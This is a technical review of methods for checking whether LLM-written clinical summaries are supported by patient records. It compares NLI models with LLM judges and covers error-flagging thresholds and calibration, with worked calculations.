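The most important boundary is between tiers 3 and 4. A statement is acceptable if a trained clinician could reasonably infer it, but drugs, doses and procedures with no basis in the conversation are still hallucinations. The tier 4 example doesn't illustrate this boundary well because the patient reports no family history, which directly contradicts the note.

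A literal LLM judge flagged 35.2% of the content of such notes, and a second judge that accepted inferences flagged 9.1%, close to the human rate. But the second judge could also look up medical terms and drug names in reference sources and use evidence from every section of the note's fact list. The literal judge had flagged a remark about a penicillin allergy in the treatment plan because the allergy was listed in another section. Part of the drop therefore came from finding explicit evidence, and the study doesn't measure how much came from accepting inferences.

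The paper's sample case also shows the risks of its approach. The patient has burning pain after meals and takes ibuprofen daily, and the doctor orders a test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The generated note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" as an assessment and omits the "likely" used in the classification. The inference-aware judge accepted the diagnosis, although the doctor never made it and the test was still pending. The diagnosis resembles the tumor diagnosis that Piya and Beheshti's checker rejected.

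The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. It accepted a possible referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend one, though the doctor didn't mention it. The sample note also gives the patient's age, which might have come from his chart, and a smoking history of 15 pack-years. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year. The patient said only that he had smoked for about 15 years, so the amount he smoked looks like a guess.

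Defenders of the strict view can reply that a plausible but unrecorded diagnosis is the error a reader is least likely to catch, because it fits the rest of the record and the reader has no reason to look it up. *Beyond Literal Summarization* concedes part of this, warning that plausible but unverifiable content is particularly dangerous in medicine. Williams found that unsupported claims were the most common failure in summaries of clinical trials.

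We can test both views by adding the line "Home medications: metformin 1000 mg twice daily" to the invented note. Without this line, the note plainly does not support "The patient has type 2 diabetes". Most people who take metformin have type 2 diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it to prevent diabetes in people at high risk.

| Standard | Verdict on "type 2 diabetes" |
|---|---|
| AgenticSum's prompt | not entailed, because the note doesn't state the diagnosis |
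| Usual definition of entailment | entailed if a reader would find the diagnosis very probable |
| CuraView's grades | weak support, which does not count as a hallucination |
| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | probably supported, as a reasonable inference |

Suppose the inference is right for nine out of ten such patients. The strict rule then flags all ten diagnoses, although nine are correct, while the lenient rule passes all ten, with nothing to distinguish the false one. If a clinician signs the summary, the false diagnosis becomes part of the record, and the next strict check will pass it because the record now explicitly supports it.

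How much inference to allow should depend on who reads the text. A doctor who has just seen the patient can correct a suggested diagnosis in a draft visit note, but one who reads a discharge summary months later usually can't tell that an LLM inferred a diagnosis. For summaries of existing records, the strict view therefore seems safer for diagnoses, allergies and drugs, though synonyms and simple medical translations should pass.

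CuraView's separate grade for indirect support is a useful compromise because it lets a reviewer see which statements are inferences. The summary can also make this clear by giving both the evidence and the conclusion, as in "takes metformin, probably for type 2 diabetes." A hospital that uses an NLI encoder should test it on pairs like this, labeled according to the hospital's own rule.

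## Do large language models judge support better than dedicated NLI models?

Strong LLM judges have outperformed dedicated NLI models in the few direct comparisons on clinical text. Weaker LLMs show little or no advantage, and even strong ones accept many statements that clinicians reject. LLM judges are also easier to adapt to a hospital's rule about clinical inference, because an evaluator can write the rule into the prompt.

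### The same task as a prompt

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the premise, the hypothesis and an instruction to decide whether the premise fully supports the hypothesis. For the invented note and the statement "The patient received ceftriaxone and vancomycin", a good judge would return "not supported", with the reason that the note doesn't mention vancomycin.

Prompts differ in how much output they require. Munnangi and colleagues had the model return only a 1 or a 0, because written reasons take more time and money. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a study of general text, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also return a reason and the exact unsupported words. In the example, those words would be "vancomycin". That prompt covers only the first unsupported passage, so finding all the errors in a summary with three would require a different prompt or a separate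 check of each statement.

| | NLI encoder | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | often 512 tokens for both texts | usually many thousands of tokens |
| Output | three probabilities | a verdict, with a reason on request |
| Repeatability | the same input gives the same score | verdicts can change between runs or with the prompt |
| Cost | low, on modest hardware | a fee per verdict, or much larger hardware |
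| Use inside a hospital | easy | possible with open models |

The difference in length matters for real notes because the discharge summaries in FACTEHR average 2,253 tokens. GPT-4o could take each whole summary as the premise. Its 987,266 verdicts cost $10,163, or about one cent each. At that rate, checking a summary with 30 facts would cost about 30 cents.

LLM judges give less repeatable verdicts than NLI models because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random. Chung and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0.1 because low values give more consistent verdicts. But their LLM sometimes got stuck repeating nonsense, and the software then retried at gradually higher temperatures. The provider of a hosted model can also replace it, which may change the verdicts even if the prompt stays the same.

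An LLM's written explanation helps a reviewer find the evidence or spot a bad inference, but the explanation is also generated text and can be wrong. Asking for one doesn't reliably improve the verdict either. When Xie and colleagues had LLMs explain before answering, accuracy on MedNLI rose from 84.8% to 87.2% for Mistral, a small open LLM, and fell from 92.8% to 91.6% for GPT-4.

Hospitals that can't send records to an outside company can run an open model themselves. Chung and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B on one machine with four GPUs. The detector that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned for discharge summaries has only 14 billion parameters, though that is still about 40 times as many as the larger BERT.

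### Direct comparisons

Xie and colleagues computed their DocLens measures with GPT-4, Mistral and TRUE, a model trained specifically for NLI. They first tested all three on MedNLI and on ANLI, a harder general dataset, and merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. The prompts for GPT-4 and Mistral included two worked examples.

| Evaluator | MedNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 81.9% | 71.5% |
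| Mistral | 84.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 86.1% |

Only a third of MedNLI's pairs are entailed, so always answering "not entailed" would be correct 67% of the time. GPT-4 clearly outperformed TRUE on both datasets, but Mistral did not.

The researchers then compared the evaluators with medical experts on claim recall, their measure of completeness. The table shows the rank correlation between each evaluator's scores and the experts' for two sections of the note.

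| Evaluator | Examination findings | Assessment and plan |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, on the same notes | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4, on the same notes | 0.68 | 0.70 |

GPT-4 agreed more closely with the experts in each comparison. However, to save the experts' time, the study used only pairs of generated notes that the two evaluators ranked in opposite orders. The evaluators agreed on most other pairs, so the average difference in quality between the evaluators is smaller than the table suggests. TRUE and Mistral can't be compared with each other because the experts rated different notes for each.

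One of the study's examples shows how a weaker judge fails. The clinician's note described clear lungs without wheezes or other abnormal sounds, an unchanged heart murmur, and an abdomen without masses or tenderness. One generated note mentioned the murmur but not that it was unchanged, and the lack of tenderness but not the lack of masses. Mistral accepted all three of the clinician's claims as supported, while GPT-4 and the experts accepted only the one about the lungs. Mistral's explanation was that a lack of tenderness could indicate a lack of masses. This is the same "half right" error as in the invented note, and it led Mistral to rate the less complete of two generated notes higher.

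Munnangi and colleagues also tried RoBERTa, an encoder, and report that it consistently did worse than frontier LLMs such as GPT-4o. They give no figures and don't explain how they fitted long notes into RoBERTa's 512-token limit. Part of its disadvantage may therefore come from missing evidence rather than poorer judgment.

They do give figures for five LLM judges, on MedNLI and on 2,468 pairs from real notes that clinical experts had labelled:

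| Judge | Accuracy, MedNLI | Accuracy, real notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.2% | 55.2% |

Llama 3 8B did passably on MedNLI's short sentences but failed on real notes. About 36% of its answers on the notes were not in the required format, and the researchers counted these as "not entailed". A judge's MedNLI score is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on long clinical text.

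GPT-4o was the best judge overall, so the researchers checked it on another 1,036 pairs labelled by clinical experts. Its accuracy was 86.7%. It accepted 96.1% of the hypotheses that the experts judged to be entailed but rejected only 64.7% of the others.

Such errors distort a groundedness score. If a share $g$ of an LLM's statements is truly supported, and the judge makes errors at these rates, the measured share is

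$$0.961\,g + 0.353\,(1-g) = 0.353 + 0.608\,g$$

An LLM with 95% of its statements supported would score 93%, and one with 80% supported would score 84%. The real gap of 15 points would shrink to 9. The error rates will differ for other kinds of text, so an evaluator should measure them on a labelled sample before correcting a score this way.

Bedi and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, also favors the LLM judge, but its labels came from GPT-5. None of these three studies reports how well both kinds of model agree with clinicians' groundedness labels on the same hospital summaries.

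### VeriFact: checking a summary against the whole record

Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, retrieves up to 50 facts from a patient's record for each statement in a summary. Llama 3.1 70B then gives one of three verdicts and a reason. The verdicts resemble the NLI labels, but a partly supported statement counts as "Not Supported", together with contradictions. For the four statements about the invented note, the correct labels are:

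| Statement | NLI label | VeriFact verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Received ceftriaxone and azithromycin | entailment | Supported |
| Reported chest pain | contradiction | Not Supported |
| Has type 2 diabetes | neutral | Not Addressed |
| Received ceftriaxone and vancomycin | neutral | Not Supported |

In the paper's sample case, an LLM summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact labelled 27 of the summary's 30 statements as Supported, two as Not Supported and one as Not Addressed. One rejected statement was that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, they did it for a procedure. A checker that only looked for the breathing tube and the shock would have missed this error.

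The other rejected statement was that the patient had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. VeriFact's reason was that the retrieved facts didn't mention it, but by the system's own definitions, the label should then have been "Not Addressed". VeriFact often used "Not Supported" when it should have used "Not Addressed", and merging the two labels raised its agreement with clinicians by 10 to 15 points on human-written summaries.

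To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. (The 2026 release of the dataset has slightly fewer statements.) Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority decided. If all three chose different labels, two more physicians reviewed the statement, and a third helped settle any remaining disagreement. The first round took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label.

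| Summary | Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| LLM-written | sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Human-written | atomic claims | 73.3% | 79.2% (negative labels merged) |
| Human-written | sentences | 66.6% | 78.5% (negative labels merged) |

For atomic claims, VeriFact's figure is nearly equal to the clinicians'. The abstract suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but it compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for atomic claims.

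The comparison has another problem. The clinicians' figures measure how often two individuals agree, while VeriFact's measure how often it matches a majority, which is less noisy. The clinicians' agreement with the majority is easy to estimate. When three clinicians split 2–1, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three labels match the majority. If pairs agree at a rate $A$, and three-way splits are rare, individual labels match the majority at a rate of

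$$\frac{1 + A}{2}$$

This gives about 94% for atomic claims and 92% for sentences in LLM-written summaries. VeriFact is therefore about as good as a clinician on sentences and worse on atomic claims. The clinicians have an advantage in this calculation because each one's vote helps form the majority. VeriFact also has an advantage, because its figures are the best from many settings that the researchers tried on the same labels.

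Agreement was lower for human-written summaries mainly because their writers knew things that were not in the available notes. Chung and colleagues warn that agreement could also fall when a clinician adds new information to an LLM's draft.

### When clinicians disagree about the errors

The high overall agreement comes mostly from statements that everyone accepted. Among the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, two clinicians agreed only 31.4% to 34.0% of the time across the four kinds of statement.

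Some of this drop comes from the selection, which leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted. A 2–1 split gives an agreement of one third. But if most errors were obvious, all three clinicians would have marked many of these statements Not Supported, and average agreement would be much higher.

The published figures suggest that roughly 7% of the statements received such unanimous votes. All three clinicians chose different labels for 478 of the 3,402 statements (14%), so those statements have an agreement of 0. For the average to be near one third, about half as many statements must have an agreement of 1, which requires a unanimous vote. This means that when one clinician called a statement unsupported, both colleagues agreed only about one time in 15.

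This makes any ground truth for errors less reliable. If only one of the three clinicians notices a real error, the majority label is "Supported", and a checker that catches the error loses a point. A checker also loses a point for finding a supporting sentence that two clinicians missed in a long record. Three other clinicians might well have labeled many of these statements differently.

Having more clinicians judge each statement would help, but it wouldn't settle cases where they apply different standards, such as whether a documented drug supports a diagnosis the record doesn't state. If clinicians also mark the evidence for their verdicts, a reviewer can tell an oversight from a difference in standards. Without that information, a difference of a few percentage points in the share of errors two checkers find may reflect which clinicians were chosen.

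### When the judge compares two answers

In the thesis, Mehenni had Prometheus-2 choose the better of two extracted values for the same concept instead of scoring each one. The model received the extraction prompt with the clinical note, both values, and a rubric that described scores from 1 to 5. It then wrote feedback and chose one of the values. One rubric covered groundedness and the other relevance.

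The choice sometimes changed when the two answers swapped places. Mehenni therefore ran every comparison in both orders, which made 50,050 comparisons for each pair of decoding methods, and calculated the win rate as

$$\text{win rate of } A = \frac{W_A}{M - T - E}$$

where $W_A$ is the number of wins for method $A$, $M$ the number of comparisons, $T$ the number of ties and $E$ the number of answers that the software could not read. In the worst case, $E$ was 15% of the comparisons.

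Using both orders prevents answer position from favoring either method overall, but it doesn't remove the noise. If the judge always picks the first answer for some pairs, each method wins half of those comparisons, and the win rate moves toward 50%. For example, if position decided half the pairs, a real preference of 66% would appear as 58%. Mehenni doesn't report how often the verdict changed when the order was reversed.

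The table shows how often ontology-constrained decoding won under each rubric:

| LLM that extracted the values | Against greedy search: groundedness / relevance | Against diverse beam search: groundedness / relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% / 58% | 54% / 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% / 60% | 57% / 57% |
| medicine-Llama3-8B | 60% / 61% | 48% / 48% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 81% / 80% | 63% / 63% |

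The win rates for groundedness and relevance never differ by more than one point. Mehenni suggests that the two qualities may be correlated, because an LLM that concentrates on relevant information may also extract it more accurately. This is plausible for some errors, since an LLM that finds the right sentence in the note is more likely to produce a value that is both correct and relevant.

But such a close match across four LLMs suggests that Prometheus-2 didn't separate the qualities. In the thesis's example of the groundedness rubric, the two answers are "Family declined to pronounce" and "Family will not revisit". Prometheus-2 rated both as factually correct, then chose the second because it was clearer and more comprehensive, neither of which is a reason to consider it better grounded. The judge had to choose one answer, so when both were grounded, it had to choose on some other basis.

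Length may partly explain this. Constrained decoding tends to produce longer answers, and the relevance rubric also rewards completeness, so a longer answer can win even if it is no more relevant. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that earlier research on general text found LLM judges biased toward longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output, although a later study found no bias toward length.

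A simple test of whether a judge separates groundedness from relevance would use answers that have only one of the two. For the concept "chest pain" and the invented note, "The patient reported chest pain" is relevant but false, while "Creatinine fell to 1.1" is true but irrelevant. The judge should score the second answer higher for groundedness and the first higher for relevance.

Prometheus-2 also did poorly when Mehenni tested it on single statements. Its F1 on MedNLI without the neutral pairs was 0.62, lower than the 0.67 from calling every statement factual. This is a reason to be cautious about the win rates, but it doesn't invalidate them, because choosing between two answers is a different task.

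In the 2024 NLI results, by contrast, Phi-3 and Zephyr had the same groundedness under greedy search but very different relevance. The thesis used other LLMs and many more values, and a win rate measures something different from an average entailment score. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable and don't establish which evaluator was right.

### Training a small judge

A hospital may want a judge that runs on a single graphics card. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained such judges without any physician labels. Their method, MedVAL, works as follows:

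1. GPT-4o writes a clean medical text and a version with deliberate errors. A number $\delta$ between 0 (no risk) and 1 (high risk) sets how serious the errors should be.
2. GPT-4o then acts as a validator and estimates the severity of the errors in both versions.
3. The software keeps the example only if the estimates are close to the intended values.
4. A smaller LLM learns from the examples that remain.

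If $v_0$ is the estimate for the clean text and $v_1$ the estimate for the altered one, the consistency score in step 3 is

$$1 - \frac{v_0^2 + (v_1 - \delta)^2 + (v_1 - v_0 - \delta)^2}{6}$$

The filter keeps an example only if its score is at least 0.9. Suppose $\delta$ is 2/3. If the validator gives the clean text 0 and the altered text 1/3, the score is 0.96, so the filter keeps the example even though the second estimate is one level too low. If both texts get 1/3, the score is 0.89 and the filter removes the example. The filter is thus stricter when the validator gives both versions the same estimate.

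For the test, 12 physicians graded 840 LLM outputs for risk. The outputs came from six tasks, including summarizing radiology reports, translating hospital summaries into Spanish and writing notes from doctor-patient conversations. The researchers compared ten LLMs, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and trained five of them with MedVAL. The table shows the share of unsafe outputs that each of the five caught and the share of safe outputs that it passed, before and after training.

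| Judge | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% → 92% | 96% → 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 79% | 65% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 84% | 64% → 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% → 85% | 81% → 83% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 79% | 86% → 91% |

The average F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.83 after training, but most of this gain came from Llama 3.2 3B, which had previously passed almost every output. Without it, the average rose only from 0.79 to 0.83. About 56% of the outputs were unsafe, so flagging every output would have given an F1 of about 0.71. GPT-4o caught fewer unsafe outputs after training, and its F1 fell slightly.

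Qwen3 4B is the most interesting model for hospitals because it came close to GPT-4o mini and is small enough to run on consumer hardware. However, training lowered its F1 for the four risk levels from 0.55 to 0.49 on notes written from conversations, the task closest to clinical documentation.

MedVAL measures more than groundedness. Its risk levels also reflect omissions and overstated certainty, and one of its tasks is answering medication questions without any source text. Aali and colleagues didn't test an NLI encoder.

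### Comparisons from 2026

LLM judges are now common in this field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, counted 28 studies that used them for clinical language tasks, including 21 for documentation. Recent tests with newer models cover radiology, patient questions and cited evidence, but they compare LLM judges with people or with each other, not with NLI encoders.

Some headline scores for LLM judges are misleading. *HalluCXR* (2026) used a Gemini model to detect hallucinations in AI-written descriptions of chest x-rays. Its F1 was 0.907 on 210 annotated descriptions, but 172 of these contained a hallucination, so flagging all of them would have given 0.901. Gemini recognized only 4 of the 38 clean descriptions as clean. On a larger set, it gave the same verdict as GPT-5.1 in 97.4% of cases. Two judges that flag nearly everything can agree very often by chance, and the two models'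 kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.515.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) similarly found that an LLM judge flagged too many LLM answers to clinical questions. The main judge rated 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while most clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. It flagged every answer that the clinicians rejected, but only 15% of its flags were correct. In a separate set, two clinicians reviewed answers that the main judge had rated unsafe and a Claude Sonnet judge had rated safe. They agreed with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could judge.

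LLM judges can also miss too many hallucinations. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) gave judges worked examples in the prompt and tested them on a mental health chatbot's answers. GPT-5's scores for detecting hallucinations ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, and GPT-4o's from 0.09 to 0.29. The paper concludes that the judges consistently underestimated how severe the hallucinations were. Whether a judge flags too much or too little thus depends on the model, the prompt and the type of text.

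Breaking the task into steps may help. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026), GPT-5 and MedGemma first turned the free text into structured facts, then compared these with an altered summary and listed the changes they found. The study compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of radiologists, but the radiologists could see a list of the altered terms, so their verdicts don't show how many changes they would have noticed unaided.

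How an evaluator counts partly supported claims can matter more than which LLM is the judge. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether the exact quotes that LLMs cite support their clinical claims, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 as judges. The first two agreed fairly well, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for the nine LLMs tested. According to GPT-5 mini, quotes fully supported only 35.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's 621 cited claims, but at least partly supported 99.0%. The claims without full support mostly added something that was not in the quote.

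## Can a score decide which generated statements a clinician must check?

A score can help a clinician decide which statements to check first, but current scores miss too many errors to justify skipping the rest. Most sentences in a good summary are supported, so even a fairly accurate checker will mostly flag sentences that are correct. The same checker may still be good enough to compare LLMs, because that only requires average scores.

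### Comparing LLMs is easier than finding errors

Suppose that 2% of LLM A's sentences and 6% of LLM B's are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of unsupported sentences but wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. It will flag 0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% = 11.4% of A's sentences and 14.2% of B's. With 10,000 sentences from each, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the checker ranks the LLMs correctly. But only 14% of the sentences it flags from A, and 34% of those from B, are unsupported.

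*CliniCIRCA* turns psychiatric records into timelines and then summarizes them. In its evaluation, an LLM judge counted 602 dating errors in the timelines, and human reviewers counted 608. But the judge missed 169 of the 175 cases in which a timeline wrongly tied a medication or personal detail from before the admission to a specific date. In the 52 summaries, the judge flagged 262 errors, of which the reviewers upheld 39. Its ranking of the summaries by number of errors still agreed well with theirs (a rank correlation of 0.77). This is partly because the human count includes only flags that the reviewers upheld, so the 34 summaries without flags count as error-free for both.

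Soni and Demner-Fushman's warning about using metrics to judge single answers fits this pattern. The 2025 review *The illusion of a perfect metric* cites older evidence for it from other kinds of text.

Even a ranking can be wrong if the checker's error rate differs between the LLMs. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 12% of A's supported sentences but only 6% of B's, because B copies the note's wording and A rewords more. The checker then flags 13.4% of A's sentences overall and 10.4% of B's, so B looks better even though it is the worse LLM.

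In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on general text and found that these also favored copied wording. The two best checkers misjudged 20% and 26% of system pairs, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that the labels showed. Neither reversed the direction of a significant difference. The two agreed much less about single claims. Although their average accuracy was nearly equal, on 5 of 14 datasets they both flagged fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged.

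### How rare unsupported sentences are

The hallucination rate of 1.47% mentioned earlier comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of mostly mock primary care consultations, and varied the prompt or the steps for writing the note. This produced 450 notes, nearly all written by GPT-4, with 12,999 sentences in total. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

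Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 contained invented information, 56 negated a clinically relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. The doctors rated 84 (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Major errors were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. Omissions were less often major (16.7%).

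The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, which produced 54 hallucinations, compared with 9 for a structured prompt without the extraction step. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that develops such software. The rate could be quite different for another LLM or type of document, but 1.47% is a reasonable starting point for a calculation.

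### How many flags are correct

At this error rate, about 147 of every 10,000 sentences are unsupported. A checker that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,853 supported sentences produces 118 correct flags and 985 false ones, so only 10.7% of its flags are correct. The checker misses the other 29 errors, and about 13 of these are major if major errors are as hard to catch as minor ones.

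The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, so a clinician would see about three flags per note, and one note in twelve would contain an error the checker missed. Flagged sentences are more likely to be unsupported, at one in nine, compared with one in 68 overall and about one in 300 among unflagged sentences.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. The strict and loose settings below assume that the scores of supported and unsupported sentences follow two bell curves of equal width.

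| Threshold | Unsupported sentences caught | Supported sentences flagged | Errors missed | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 42% | 1% | 85 | 99 | 39% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 29 | 985 | 11% |
| Loose | 94.5% | 30% | 8 | 2,956 | 4% |

AUROC summarizes performance at every threshold, so a single AUROC covers all three rows. But a hospital has to choose one row, as *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) points out for a similar task.

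Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common errors are. At the middle setting, precision would be 34% if 6.1% of sentences were unsupported, as in the MIMIC summaries that Bedi and colleagues tested, and 89% if half were. Precision measured on a test set with many planted errors will therefore be much higher than precision on a ward.

Because most sentences are supported, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real scientific peer reviews with 20 hallucinations (1.7%). One detector found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged about three of the other reviews (0.3%). If a checker did this well on clinical notes, clinicians could review its flags quickly, but it would still miss 15% of the errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations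 in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reported weaker results on medical text, where at best 50.6% of the flagged claims were real hallucinations.

Ye and colleagues warn that false alarms reduce doctors' trust and lead to alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention to warnings. They suggest accepting more false alarms for high-stakes content such as drug doses, and fewer where reviewers have little time. A hospital could do this by setting a separate threshold for each section of a note.

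### Why 0.9 does not mean 90%

A score is calibrated if it matches how often statements with that score are supported, so that 90% of the statements with a score of 0.9 are supported. An NLI model that is calibrated on its training data usually won't be calibrated on a hospital's notes.

One reason is the base rate. About a third of NLI training pairs are entailed, while 98.5% of the sentences in Asgari and colleagues' notes were supported. If nothing else differed between the two kinds of text, the true probability $p'$ behind a score $p$ would be given by

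$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{0.9853/0.0147}{(1/3)/(2/3)} \approx 134 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.9 would then mean a 99.9% chance of support, and even a score of 0.3 would mean 98%. But the texts also differ in other ways. A false statement that copies most of its words from the note, such as "Creatinine was 1.8 at discharge", may also score 0.9. The first effect makes scores understate the chance of support and the second makes them overstate it, and the size of each can't be calculated without labelled examples from the hospital.

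*Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) reports that its entailment-style scorer's calibration varied with task and model size. Scores with the same name can also have different scales. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) compared the "faithfulness" scores of three software libraries. One library's scores clustered near 0, another's at 0 and 1, and the third's also at values such as 0.4 and 0.6.

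A threshold may carry over better between datasets than between scorers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), thresholds tuned on one dataset worked almost as well on another with the same scorer, but much worse with a different scorer. Its datasets did not contain hospital notes, and Bedi and colleagues found that thresholds transferred less reliably between medical domains.

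### Setting the threshold on local notes

At the common default threshold of 0.5, checkers missed Bedi and colleagues' target (an unflagged error in at most 15% of summaries) in 5 of 7 tests. Where the NLI model met it, on x-ray reports, it did so by flagging 58% of the sentences. Their calibration method needs only a labelled sample, and a hospital could apply it to entailment scores as follows:

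1. Draw a random sample of documents that the hospital's own LLM wrote from its own records.
2. Have at least two clinicians label every sentence as supported or unsupported, since clinicians often disagree about errors.
3. Score every sentence exactly as the software will in daily use.
4. For each document, find the highest score of any unsupported sentence. If this score is above the threshold, an error escapes.
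5. Choose the lowest threshold at which few enough documents have an escaped error.

For $n$ documents, of which $k$ have an escaped error, and a target risk $\alpha$, the condition in step 5 is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

With 100 documents and a target of 15%, errors may go undetected in at most 14 documents. The added 1 is a safety margin for the next, unseen document.

This target is less strict than it sounds because it counts documents that contain no errors. With 29 sentences per note and 1.47% of them unsupported, about 35 of 100 notes would contain an error if errors were independent. Missing an error in 14 of those 100 notes would mean missing one in 40% of the notes that contain errors. The guarantee is an average over all documents, so the risk could be higher for one department or for very long stays. If the LLM, the prompt or the type of note changes, the guarantee no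 longer holds and the hospital needs a new sample.

Labelling takes a long time because errors are rare. To find 100 unsupported sentences at a rate of 1.47%, clinicians would have to label about 6,800 sentences. At the 2.4 minutes per label in Chung and colleagues' study, one clinician would need about 270 hours. Even then, if a score caught 80 of the 100 unsupported sentences, the margin of error on that 80% would be about 8 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues saved time by having GPT-5 label the calibration data, which they used to set thresholds for their LLM judge. With those thresholds, the judge flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians considered unsupported in documents they had labelled.

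Choosing sentences for review and measuring an LLM's error rate need different thresholds. The strict setting in the earlier table misses more than half of the errors, but false alarms offset these misses, so it flags 1.6% of sentences, close to the true error rate of 1.47%. Godbole and Jia tuned a checker's threshold so that misses and false alarms would cancel out. On one dataset, this reduced the average error in the estimated hallucination rate from 14.4 to 3.4 points, whereas tuning for balanced accuracy raised it to 20.2 points.

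Flags also help only if readers act on them. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half with flags. They edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. The trial was mainly about omissions, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason for hospitals to measure corrections as well as flags.

### Scoring attention, and withholding text

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, score groundedness without an NLI model. Their method, ClinTrace, uses the attention weights that an LLM computes anyway as it writes. For each generated token $t$, the software averages the weights on each source token $i$ over all layers and heads (parallel attention units), which gives $\bar{a}_t(i)$. It adds these up within each source sentence $S_j$ and keeps the largest sum:

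$$c_t = \max_j \sum_{i \in S_j} \bar{a}_t(i)$$

The average of $c_t$ over a generated sentence is its groundedness score. The idea is that attention concentrates on one source sentence when the LLM is reporting it and spreads out when the LLM is inventing something.

Yan and colleagues tested two LLMs on 1,662 online doctor-patient conversations and 1,603 radiology reports, with labels from Claude Opus 4.6. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the AUROC was 0.767, about the same as for a simple embedding comparison (0.764). For Qwen3-8B, a general model, the AUROC was 0.586 even with the best of six ways of combining the token scores, compared with 0.697 for embeddings.

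Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the medical model's sentences for review raised the share of supported sentences in the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. This means about 82% of the withheld sentences were unsupported, but they made up only 43% of all unsupported sentences. The share of correct flags was high because 38% of all the sentences were unsupported. If the method caught the same share of unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged the same share of supported ones in notes with a 1.47% error rate, only about 10% of its flags would be correct.

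The method takes almost no compute, but it needs access to the LLM's attention weights, which hosted commercial models generally don't provide. The weights also show only which source text the LLM attended to, not whether it reported that text correctly. If an LLM turned "Denies chest pain" into "The patient reported chest pain", it would probably have attended strongly to the right sentence, and the false statement would get a high score.

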